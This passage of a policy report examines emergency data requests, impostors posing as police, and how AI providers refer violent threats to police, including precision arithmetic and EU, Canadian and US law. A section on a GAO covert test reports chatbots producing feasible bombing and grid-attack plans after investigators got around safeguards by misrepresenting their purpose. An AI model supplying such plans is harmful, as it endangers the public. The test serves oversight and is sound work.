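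Meta handles far more. It received 81,064 requests of all kinds from US authorities in the first half of 2025, and roughly 4,900 of them (6%) were emergencies, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The data site Voronoi puts emergency requests worldwide at about 46,000. Meta has postponed its figures for the second half of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Discord's figures, described earlier, imply somewhat fewer than 1,800 emergency requests between March 2025 and March 2026.

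*Global requests for user information* shows that Google released some data in response to 82% of government requests in the first half of 2024. That rate covers warrants and subpoenas as well as emergency requests, so it can't be compared with Apple's 79%.

OpenAI received only ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one, which is weak evidence that it is stricter than Apple. Two more disclosures would have tripled its rate. In the same period, OpenAI released data in response to 83% of requests for content and 65% of requests for other data, so it wasn't refusing police requests in general. It hasn't explained why it released no data for the other nine emergency requests.

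Apple's report is more informative because it separates two kinds of failure. Apple rejected or challenged 258 requests, about 8%, for reasons such as being vague or not showing an emergency. Another 433 produced no data for other reasons, such as Apple having nothing relevant. OpenAI's nine could include both kinds.

The usefulness of the data probably matters too. Apple's example of an emergency is a missing person, and its records of connections to Apple services may help police find that person. A chatbot company mainly has what someone typed, so police may struggle to explain how obtaining a conversation would help avert the harm.

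Counting rules also affect the rates. Apple and Google count a request as successful if they release any data, even if police wanted much more. Snap calculates its rates when it publishes a report, so a request that police correct afterwards can stay counted as a failure.

The quality of requests varies by country. Apple rejected 13 of India's 17 requests but 18 of the 1,009 from the UK, where police forces use trained specialists to request communications data. Within the EU, having a central office seems to help only a little. The average success rate for requests of all kinds in 2024 was 77% in countries with a central office and 73% in the others, according to Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025).

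Europol's figures also suggest that police in different countries mean different things by an emergency. In 2024, French authorities sent 19,186 emergency requests to the providers in Europol's sample, more than half of their requests to those providers. German authorities sent 4,595, about 3% of theirs. France is unlikely to have had four times as many emergencies as Germany, so French police may use the emergency route for cases that German police handle through ordinary requests. The figures can't show whether those cases were urgent.

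Emergency requests to these providers from across the EU rose from 2,657 in 2018 to 28,608 in 2024, according to Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025), while requests of all kinds grew only about 3.5-fold. In 2024, Meta received three quarters of the emergency requests and Google received a tenth (2,861).

### How impostors obtained data

In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police, according to *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. Apple's guidelines said that it might contact the supervisor of an officer who made an emergency request, so a request could get through without Apple contacting a supervisor.

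Discord was also deceived, which shows that checking an email address isn't enough. The company told Krebs on Security, a cybercrime news site, that it had confirmed the request came from a genuine police account, but later learned that someone else had taken control of the account. Meta said it blocks accounts that it knows are compromised, according to Engadget's *Apple, Facebook and Discord reportedly gave user data to hackers*, but this can't stop the first request from a newly stolen account.

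Criminals used data obtained through fake emergency requests to break into accounts and to extort women and minors, sometimes for sexual images, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Impostors can exploit emergency requests because the requests are urgent and no judge checks the officer's claims first. Krebs on Security (2022) described how impostors claimed that innocent people would suffer or die unless the company answered at once. An employee who receives such a request may fear that hesitating will cause a death. Providers also can't know every police force that might write to them. The United States alone has about 18,000 police organizations, according to a follow-up by Krebs on Security (2022).

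The problem had grown by November 2024, when the FBI warned companies about it in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*. Criminals were selling access to stolen government email accounts, and one claimed to have accounts from more than 25 countries. Another offered $100 lessons in making false requests. The FBI judged that criminals were probably using such accounts to get customers' data, though sellers on criminal forums may exaggerate. PayPal refused one false request, which cited an investigation into child trafficking and included a case number.

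Impostors were still succeeding in 2025. That September, the cable company Charter received an emergency request in the name of a real officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida. Charter answered within minutes with a customer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address, Wired reported. The sender belonged to a group that sells people's personal details. According to TechSpot, the sheriff's office called the impersonation "definitely concerning", and Charter declined to comment. The group also claimed to have deceived Apple and Amazon, but it had a reason to exaggerate because such claims could attract customers.

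An impostor who deceived an AI provider could get a user's conversations, which could do more damage than an address. They might include things the user has never told anyone, such as an affair, an illness or violent thoughts, and a blackmailer could use any of these. OpenAI's low disclosure rate may offer some protection, although nobody outside the company knows whether any of the requests it refused were false.

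### When the officer is real but the emergency is not

Even an officer whose identity has been confirmed may claim an emergency that doesn't exist. Between 2003 and 2006, FBI staff claimed urgency in more than 700 "exigent letters" asking phone companies for customers' call records. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that staff had often sent the letters when there was no emergency. In many of them, staff also promised that subpoenas would follow, although nobody had applied for any.

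A more recent example is the Louisiana detective described earlier, whose request Verizon answered after a house fire. A call to his station would have confirmed his name and badge number without revealing that the fire had been out for hours.

It isn't known how common such overstatement is. Apple's 258 rejected or challenged requests give some indication, but they include unclear requests from officers who may have had a real emergency and forgotten to explain the danger. The 2,652 cases in which Apple provided data may also include some where an officer invented a convincing danger.

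### Ways to check a request, and what they cost

The simplest check is for the provider to look up the police force's number independently, call it and ask whether the named officer made the request. This would stop many impostors who have stolen an email account, because they don't control the force's switchboard. The FBI advises companies with doubts to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. The call takes time, and a small police station may have nobody at 2 a.m. who knows about the case. A call to a foreign force may also need an interpreter.

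Verified portals do some of this checking in advance. The portal operator confirms officers' identities when they register, and providers accept requests only from registered accounts. Kodex's founder told Krebs on Security (2024) that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests the company had handled in a year, about 30%, had failed a second check. Some of these may have come from genuine officers who made mistakes, but with so many failures, an official email address is probably weak evidence that a request is genuine.

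A criminal with a registered portal account looks trustworthy to every provider that uses the portal. Krebs on Security also found criminals claiming to sell access to Kodex accounts. In September 2025, Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account in its own portal for police, but said the account had made no requests and obtained no data. Portals are still better than email, since the operator can suspend a suspicious account for every provider at once. But an officer who has never registered may have to do so during an emergency.

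Europol's project has a list of authorized police email domains that providers can consult. Checking it should expose a sender who uses an invented address, but it wouldn't have helped Discord, because the request Discord received came from a genuine police account.

Digital signatures would provide stronger evidence that a request is genuine. A police force would hold a secret key, ideally on a physical card, and its software would use the key to attach a code to each request. The provider would check the code with a matching public key. A valid code would show that someone with the force's secret key had signed the request and that nobody had altered it since. A thief who had only an officer's email password couldn't produce a valid signature.

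Digital signatures are difficult to adopt because they require issuing keys to 18,000 US police organizations and thousands more abroad, replacing lost cards, and canceling the keys of officers who leave. Senators proposed a bill in 2021 to bring digital signatures to court orders, but Congress didn't pass it. The bill wouldn't have changed most emergency requests, because they don't come with a court order.

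None of these methods would have exposed the Louisiana detective, because they verify who is asking and not whether the danger is real. A judge can check afterwards whether it was. In California, police who obtain electronic data in an emergency must explain the emergency to a court within three court days. If the judge finds there was no emergency, police must destroy the data, and the person concerned must be told. This adds paperwork to genuine rescues but doesn't delay them.

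The EU has adopted a version of this approach. Its E-Evidence Regulation has applied in full since August 18, 2026, and lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider in another, as it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force* (2026) explains. In an emergency, the provider has eight hours to comply. Police can sometimes order identifying data about a user without prior approval from a judge or prosecutor, but they must seek approval within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use.

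The regulation also moves orders onto a dedicated computer system, which should make impersonation harder. But it replaces requests that providers could refuse at their discretion with orders they must generally obey. Some providers told Europol that they might stop answering voluntary requests once the new system was running. That could leave police without a quick way to get data in cases the regulation doesn't cover, such as a search for a missing person when no crime is suspected.

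Later court review does little to stop impostors directly, since they won't go to court to justify a false request. But it could help expose them if police had to send the provider a copy of each court filing. If no copy arrived within a week, the provider could call the police force, learn that the officer had never asked for the data, and warn the customer that a stranger had her address.

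## How accurate are referrals, and what would show it?

No AI provider is known to have published an accuracy rate for its police referrals. The only public figure is OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That count doesn't measure accuracy, because it could include 150 people who were about to attack someone, or none.

### What OpenAI's figure leaves out

Rijo points out that when OpenAI announced the figure on October 30, it didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. OpenAI also hasn't said how many cases its staff reviewed before making these 200 referrals.

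Companies could easily publish the number of cases they review, and readers would learn a lot from it. If staff investigated 250 cases in depth and referred 200, they sent police most of the cases that worried them. If they investigated 20,000 and still referred 200, they rejected 99 cases for each one they referred, and outsiders would want to know how they chose.

Figures for earlier quarters would help test the looser criteria that OpenAI adopted around the start of 2026. Suppose it made 50 referrals a quarter under the old criteria and 200 under the new ones, with about the same number of users. The outcomes of the extra 150 would show whether the change was worthwhile.

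OpenAI claims that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". According to Rijo, it supports this with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The farmer denies guilt, so his case can't yet show that OpenAI disrupted a plot. Even if both referrals were correct, they would be only two cases that OpenAI chose from more than 200.

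### What the Community Safety Report will contain

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", and explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, how effective its safeguards are and which policies have changed.

OpenAI will decide which data are relevant. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing figures on referrals by country, account bans or chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. The examples it publishes could also mislead if it chooses the clearest successes. Ten cases drawn at random from all its referrals would be more informative.

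A single total for the six months would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI changed its safeguards partway through. On October 31, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new safeguards, including automatic chat endings, would start within weeks. A user whose chat ends early may never write the message that would have led to a referral, so referrals could fall in December even if the danger did not. Monthly figures would at least show any such drop.

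### Why a very good system can still be wrong most of the time

Attacks are so rare that even excellent software will flag far more harmless people than attackers. The numbers in this example are assumptions and don't describe any real provider.

Suppose a provider has 1 billion users in a year, and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its software flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then refer 95% of the planners they see and 0.1% of the harmless users they see.

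| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Planners as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by software | 99 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.01% |
| Referred to police | About 94 | About 1,000 | About 9% |
| Referred, if reviewers pass 1% of false flags | About 94 | About 10,000 | About 0.9% |

The last column of the bottom two rows gives the precision of the referrals, the share that are correct. In the third row, the reviewers dismiss 999 of every 1,000 harmless people they see, yet about ten in eleven referrals are mistaken. If they dismiss only 990, more than 99% are mistaken.

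A shorter calculation gives the same result. Before screening, there are about 10 million harmless users for every planner. The software is 990 times as likely to flag a planner as a harmless user (99% divided by 0.1%), and the reviewers are 950 times as likely to refer a flagged planner as a flagged harmless user (95% divided by 0.1%). Multiplying 990 by 950 gives 940,500, and dividing 10 million by that gives between 10 and 11 harmless people referred for every planner referred. Reducing this to one harmless person per planner would require the combined figure of 940,500 to be about ten times higher. Halving the reviewers' false alarm rate would halve the ratio, but it would barely change if the software caught the 1% of planners it misses.

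The multiplication is valid only if the software and the reviewers make mistakes independently, which they probably don't. Reviewers see only the harmless conversations that a model has already flagged as dangerous, such as a novelist's realistic shooting scenes. If reviewers would refer only 0.1% of ordinary harmless conversations but 2% of these harder ones, they would refer 20,000 harmless people, and precision would fall below 0.5%. Reviewers may also easily recognize the planners that the software catches, because it tends to catch the most explicit ones. But this would make little difference, since it could raise the number of planners referred from 94 to at most 99.

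A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because here it means wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless users over a whole year. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations at random, and each user had 200 conversations a year, it would flag about 18% of harmless users, or around 180 million people, at least once.

The assumption of 100 planners is the easiest to dispute. It might suit mass shootings, but OpenAI has also referred people over threats to a former girlfriend and a son. The worldwide homicide rate is between five and six per 100,000 people a year, so a billion people at average risk would include more than 50,000 victims a year. Most killers presumably don't discuss their plans with a chatbot. But if 1,000 users were planning attacks instead of 100, the same software and reviewers would refer about 940 planners and 1,000 harmless people, and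 precision would be 48%.

The arithmetic can't prove that most real referrals are mistaken, because nobody knows how many users are planning violence or how accurate the reviewers are. The example produces about 1,100 referrals a year, which is not far from OpenAI's recent pace, but this is a coincidence and not evidence that OpenAI's precision is 9%.

### When the threat itself counts

So far, a referral has counted as correct only if the user was planning an attack. A provider could also count a referral as correct if the user made a serious threat without planning an attack. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 harmless people in the example had written an explicit threat against a real person. Precision would rise from 9% to 73%, even though the reviewers had referred the same people.

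The broader definition makes sense because making a threat can itself be a crime, as Zhou's guilty plea in Florida shows, and the person threatened may want protection even if an attack is unlikely. However, a provider could score well on it without preventing any attacks. Reviewers choose conversations because they contain apparent threats, so most referrals will contain one.

A provider that publishes a precision figure should say whether it counts referrals that involved a serious threat or only those that involved a planned attack, and preferably give both figures. If, for example, 73% of referrals involved a serious threat and 9% involved a planned attack, police could reasonably respond to a typical referral by talking to the person at the door before considering a tactical team.

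### What child-safety reports show

Reports of child sexual abuse material are the closest comparison for which police have measured quality, though they are much more common. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC about 63,000 of these reports a quarter, roughly 300 for every violence referral in the following quarter.

Police can't use many of the child-safety reports they receive, even though these should be easier to get right than reports of threatened violence. Software can match an uploaded image against a known one, and a reviewer can usually see what the image shows without having to predict what the user will do.

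Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that about 48% described nothing criminal under German law. In Ireland, police confirmed 852 (20%) of 4,192 reports in 2020 as child abuse material and considered 409 (10%) actionable, according to police figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

These shares can include reports that providers were right to send. US law may require a provider to report an image that is legal in Germany, and police may be unable to act on a correct report because the user's IP address is too old to trace. A provider that counted only the reports it sent would not detect any of these problems.

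Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, looked at why US police struggle with such reports. Officers said they received too many and often couldn't tell which to investigate first, because two reports might look alike when only one would lead to a child being abused. Many reports also lacked basic details. A correct referral can therefore be useless if the provider leaves out the user's location or the messages that explain the threat.

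A person can also share child sexual abuse material without being a danger to children. Facebook examined 150 accounts that it had reported to NCMEC in 2020 and early 2021, and estimated that more than 75% of the users had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared an image out of outrage or as a tasteless joke. The law still required Facebook to report them, so the reports were correct. The share of correct reports can therefore be high even when few of the people reported are dangerous. The same is true if a referral to police counts as correct whenever it contains a threat.

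Nearly all US providers send their child-safety reports to NCMEC, which can sort them by quality before passing them on. Violence referrals have no equivalent clearinghouse. One may go to the FBI and the next to a sheriff's office, so nobody sees them all, which makes their accuracy harder to measure. But there are few enough violence referrals that a provider could follow up on each one. One employee could phone the police about 200 cases in a quarter.

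### What covert tests have recorded

Outsiders can also test a provider by posing as a dangerous user. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did something close to this in spring 2026. According to its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, GAO investigators got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings and two were for attacks on the electrical grid.

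All four platforms' safeguards reacted at some point, but investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO reports a single yes-or-no result for whether each platform refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, so readers can't tell which companies, if any, suspended a test account.

GAO's summary of the tests doesn't mention any report to police, but a company may still have made one. An investigator would notice if an account stopped working, but a provider that reports a user has little reason to tell that user. To find out, GAO would have had to ask the companies or the police.

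The test conversations are still relevant to how reviewers work. They contained specific targets and methods, and sometimes an exact date, but the chatbots supplied much of this detail. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that in one test the chatbot chose a date when public events would draw large crowds. Software that examined only the user's messages might have missed the most alarming part of the conversation.

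Anthropic told GAO that a determined tester can get harmful content from a chatbot by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The same misrepresentation could mislead a human reviewer, who might mistake the conversation for research or fiction.

The tests can't provide a detection rate, because investigators ran only one on each platform. They also didn't disclose which platform produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

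GAO could adapt its method to test referrals. Investigators might write 50 conversations modeled on those of real attackers and 50 modeled on those of novelists, hunters and angry employees. They would then ask each company which conversations its software flagged, when a person read them and what that person decided. The FBI would need to know in advance, so that nobody sent armed officers to an investigator's home. The test would show whether staff notice dangerous-looking text and apply their own rules to it, but not whether they can identify dangerous people, since none of the testers would be dangerous.

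### Following up referrals

The best evidence about real users would come from police. Three months after each referral, a provider could ask the police force to report on a short form whether officers located the user, what they found, what they did and whether the user later hurt anyone.

What officers found is the most important evidence of whether a referral was accurate, because the referral may itself prevent the attack that would have proved it correct. A user who had the gun he mentioned and a sketch of the school's entrances was probably dangerous even if no attack followed, while a user who instead had a long draft of a thriller probably was not.

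Even one quarter's results would be informative. If police found signs of preparation in 20 of 200 cases, the rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out a system that is right half the time. Some police forces would refuse to share details of an investigation, but many could answer a few yes-or-no questions without naming anyone.

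### Auditing the cases that staff dismissed

Following up referrals can't reveal missed threats, so someone also has to examine the cases that staff didn't refer. A random sample would be almost useless. In the earlier example, reviewers dismiss about 999,000 flagged users, of whom only five are planning an attack. If an auditor read 10,000 of those cases chosen at random, there would be about a 5% chance that they included even one of the five.

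Auditors would do better to concentrate on cases just below the threshold, such as users whom staff investigated in depth and then banned without telling police. They could also work backwards from crimes by asking the large providers, when police arrest someone for a planned attack, whether staff had ever reviewed that person's account. This would uncover missed threats in cases less well known than Tumbler Ridge, including attacks that police stopped in time.

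An audit should also check whether reviewers agree. If two reviewers read the same 500 cases separately and disagree on 100, referral depends partly on which reviewer gets the case. To reduce hindsight bias, auditors could mix conversations written by past attackers with harmless ones and hide the outcomes from the reviewers.

### Timing and appeals

Even a correct referral can't prevent an attack if it reaches police afterwards, so providers should measure how long each step takes. They know when the user sent the message, when the software flagged it, when a person first read it and when they contacted police. The police know when the warning reached officers near the user. Providers should publish times for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the typical time, because the median could be two hours even if one case waited over a weekend.

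A provider could cut its handover time by skipping the second review, but it would then probably refer more harmless people. Readers need both the handover time and the precision of referrals to tell whether a faster system is better.

Appeals would bring in facts that reviewers didn't have. A novelist could send the manuscript, and a user who had falsely claimed to have a gun could explain that he was drunk. But people can appeal only if they know about the referral, and they may not know if police investigated them without visiting. A provider could tell them later, once police confirmed that this wouldn't put anyone at risk.

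A provider that grants no appeals may be making no mistakes, or it may be refusing to correct them even after police find no crime. In 2021, Google's software flagged a photo that a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler's groin for a doctor. The New York Times reported the next year that police had investigated him and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account.

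## Should providers be legally required to report threats?

The European Union already requires some providers to report threats to the authorities. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024 and binds hosting services of every size. These services store information provided by users, at their request, and include social networks, web hosts and cloud storage.

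### How the EU duty works

Article 18, *Notification of suspicions of criminal offences*, requires a provider that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. This applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is likely to happen.

The table compares this duty with the US emergency exception and with two rules in Canada's federal privacy law.

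| Rule | Must the provider report? | Trigger | Must the matter be urgent? | Does it cover suicide risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 18 | Yes | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | No | Generally not, because suicide isn't a crime |
| US, emergency exception | No | Good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, emergency rule | No | An emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security | Yes | Yes |
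| Canada, crime rule | No | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a past, present or coming offense | No | No |

EU law would require a provider to report the man with the rifle. It would also require a report on a user who boasts convincingly of having stabbed a stranger last year, whereas the US exception would cover him only if someone were still in danger. The preamble to the EU law adds that the circumstances must reasonably justify the suspicion, so a reviewer needn't report the employee who threatens his boss and then asks for help with a polite email.

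Providers still can't be sure what Article 18 covers. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*, a questionnaire about the duty, says it remains open to interpretation which national offenses count and what information a provider must send. The duty was nearly two years old when the consultation closed in January 2026 (European Commission, *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation*, 2026).

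The provider must inform the country concerned, which can be where the suspected crime takes place or where the suspect or victim is. If a man in Lyon threatens a woman in Brussels, both France and Belgium are concerned. A provider that can't identify the country with reasonable certainty can inform the police in the country where it is established, Europol, or both. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) runs a central portal for these reports, but a company's staff must register before using it.

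Article 18 doesn't require providers to look for threats, and another article of the same law forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor users. The duty to report starts only when a provider "becomes aware" of a possible threat. It is debatable whether a company is aware of a conversation its software has flagged but no employee has read.

### Does the EU duty cover chatbots?

The answer depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service. ChatGPT saves conversations so that users can return to them, which looks like storing information at a user's request. But people use a chatbot to get answers, and the provider generates half of what it stores, so a court could decide that the storage is incidental.

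Some features fit the definition of a hosting service better than others. If a user publishes a conversation through a public link, the provider hosts it much as a social network hosts a post. A private chat with the history turned off fits the definition least. The EU could also regulate ChatGPT's web search as a search engine, but that wouldn't settle whether Article 18 applies, because it binds only hosting services.

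In the Strasbourg case, French police reportedly learned of the man's conversation through the FBI. If Article 18 covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary must itself inform the authorities in the country concerned. It must also report when it has only a suspicion, whereas OpenAI's own policy requires an imminent and credible risk.

### What Canadian law permits now

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses (PIPEDA) lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay, if that person is alive. US law has no such requirement. Notice would give a harmless person, such as a novelist, a chance to explain himself, but it could also warn someone who is armed and planning an attack.

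A separate rule lets a company volunteer information to a government institution if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law or is about to. This rule doesn't require an emergency or notice to the user, so a provider would probably prefer it for threats against other people.

These rules make it hard to blame Canadian privacy law for OpenAI's silence before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The law would have allowed, but not required, OpenAI's managers to tell the RCMP if they had believed that Van Rootselaar was about to commit a crime.

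### What Bill C-34 would add

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and place duties on large social media and chatbot services. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, lists two duties that matter most for threats of violence.

One option is to require chatbots to intervene in the conversation. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could cause death or serious bodily harm, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. This duty would apply even if no employee ever read the conversation, but the user could ignore the advice.

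The other is a duty of disclosure. Each service would have to publish a digital safety plan with its "criteria and processes, if any" for notifying police of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. It would also have to include statistics on these notifications. Because of the words "if any", a company without criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none.

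Bill C-34 would therefore not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, but it would have made the company publish the test it applied to her account. Canadian officials could then have argued about that test before the shooting instead of afterwards.

The Commission could also put pressure on companies with weak criteria. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP that a user may kill or seriously harm someone. Guidelines normally aren't binding, but a company that ignored them would have to explain why after an attack. The government also says that the bill wouldn't require services to monitor all content and that it excludes private messaging. However, the bill does cover chatbot conversations, which are just as private.

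The bill is not yet law, and an amendment could still turn its disclosure rule into a duty to report. In early November the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, and the law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticized the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before the committee in late November, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

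### Bills in the United States, and the UK's position

Members of Congress have tried several times to extend mandatory reporting beyond child safety. In 2015 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr proposed that companies report terrorist activity once they knew of it. In 2020 Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn proposed the See Something, Say Something Online Act, under which platforms would have reported suspected serious crimes, including violent threats, to the Justice Department. In 2023 a Senate committee approved a bill on reporting online drug sales. Congress passed none of these proposals at the time.

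Some states have instead regulated how chatbots respond to a user in crisis. Under a California law in force since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York has a similar law. Both laws deal with self-harm, and neither requires companies to report a planned attack to the police.

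The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk from illegal content, which includes threats to kill. The Act also includes a duty to report child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency, but no such duty for threats of violence.

### The duty alleged in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A court could create a duty to report threats without new legislation. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), families, survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district had brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California by November 2026. The plaintiffs say OpenAI had a duty to warn police once two of its reviewers had recommended doing so.

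US law doesn't generally make people liable for failing to warn others about a dangerous person, but there are exceptions for certain relationships. The plaintiffs rely on the best-known exception, from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

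OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is true, but a court could still extend the reasoning behind therapists' liability to a new kind of relationship. A bigger difficulty for the plaintiffs is that California has since limited that liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. The public doesn't yet know whether the conversations OpenAI's staff read in June 2025 identified a potential victim.

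British Columbia makes eight claims against OpenAI, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). One is that the company failed to warn police. Another, "negligent undertaking", is that it publicly took on the job of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. A third is that it supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other costs.

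If the negligent undertaking claim makes a company liable because it promised to refer threats, lawyers could advise companies to promise less. Bill C-34 would counteract this by requiring companies to publish whatever criteria they have for referring threats.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. This argument fits the claims about ChatGPT's replies better than the claim that the company failed to alert the police. A court could rule that everything ChatGPT wrote was protected speech and still consider whether staff who had read the conversations should have reported them.

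The judge may not reach that question. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that under British Columbia's rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs. At least one family had already sued in British Columbia. In a claim filed in March, the mother of a wounded 12-year-old alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the shooter's long-range planning (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*).

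No public ruling has decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on a narrower dispute and ordered the release of most of the chat logs on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She withheld conversations about making weapons and explosives for now.

Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding weakens the argument that the Act covers chatbots, but it concerns what OpenAI proved when it asked to keep documents secret. Another court could hear better arguments and decide that the Act does apply.

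### The case for a duty

The simplest argument for a legal duty to report is consistency. Whether police hear about a threat depends partly on which chatbot the person making it uses. Under a common legal test, intended victims would have the same protection whichever provider was involved, and users would know in advance what can lead to a report. The duty would also protect companies that report threats from losing customers to a rival that advertises that it doesn't.

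However, a legal duty doesn't make reporting consistent if companies can't tell what it requires. The Commission's consultation suggests that Article 18 has this problem. Reviewers could disagree about what counts as "suspicion" as much as they now disagree about what counts as "imminent".

Supporters also argue that a private company shouldn't have the final say on whether police are warned. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators wanted to warn police and that managers stopped them. Managers may weigh bad publicity, lost subscribers or a pending deal, while the people in danger have no say. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a law firm's advertisement seeking clients, asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting or only the risk of reporting too much.

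A legal duty to report would weaken that veto only if its threshold were low enough. If the law had required OpenAI to report every imminent and credible threat, its managers could have made the same decision and claimed to be obeying the law, because they concluded in June 2025 that they didn't have such a threat. They would have had a much harder time defending that decision under the EU's threshold, because some employees reportedly saw a risk of real violence, which sounds like the suspicion that the EU requires. But the lower threshold would also have required OpenAI to report every other user whose conversations worried staff as much.

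### The case against a duty

A company that can be punished only for failing to report has a reason to report too many people. Suppose it expects to pay $10 million if it fails to report someone who then attacks, and each report costs $100 in staff time. It saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 100,000. At that threshold, it would report 99,999 people who wouldn't attack for each one who would, and it wouldn't pay for the harm to them.

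A similar rule has required US banks and other financial firms to report suspicious transactions for decades, and they now file more than four million reports a year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The group isn't neutral, because banks want fewer reporting duties. A report that nobody follows up today may also help an investigator later, whereas a warning about an imminent attack is much less useful once the attack has happened.

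Legislators can reduce this incentive by punishing only deliberate failures. US child-safety law already takes this approach and fines providers that "knowingly and willfully" fail to report. Under that standard, a company would not be fined for honestly judging a threat to be fiction, but it could be fined if its managers believed their investigators' warning and stayed silent to avoid a scandal.

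A badly drafted reporting law would quickly strain the police. Germany passed a law requiring large social networks to report certain criminal posts, including threats, to its federal police from February 2022. The police expected about 250,000 reports a year. Google and Meta challenged the law, and within weeks a court in Cologne ruled that the reporting rule conflicted with EU law, so Germany never learned whether its police could handle that many reports.

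A legal duty to report could also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them, even more than voluntary referrals may already do. The closest evidence comes from laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and found that these laws were associated with a 5% rise in homicides. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous.

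One study isn't enough to settle the question. A chatbot also can't treat anyone as a therapist can, so less treatment is lost when a user stops talking to it. A legal duty to report threats would further discourage users from speaking openly mainly if it led to many more reports or made people more aware of them.

### When a company searches on the government's behalf

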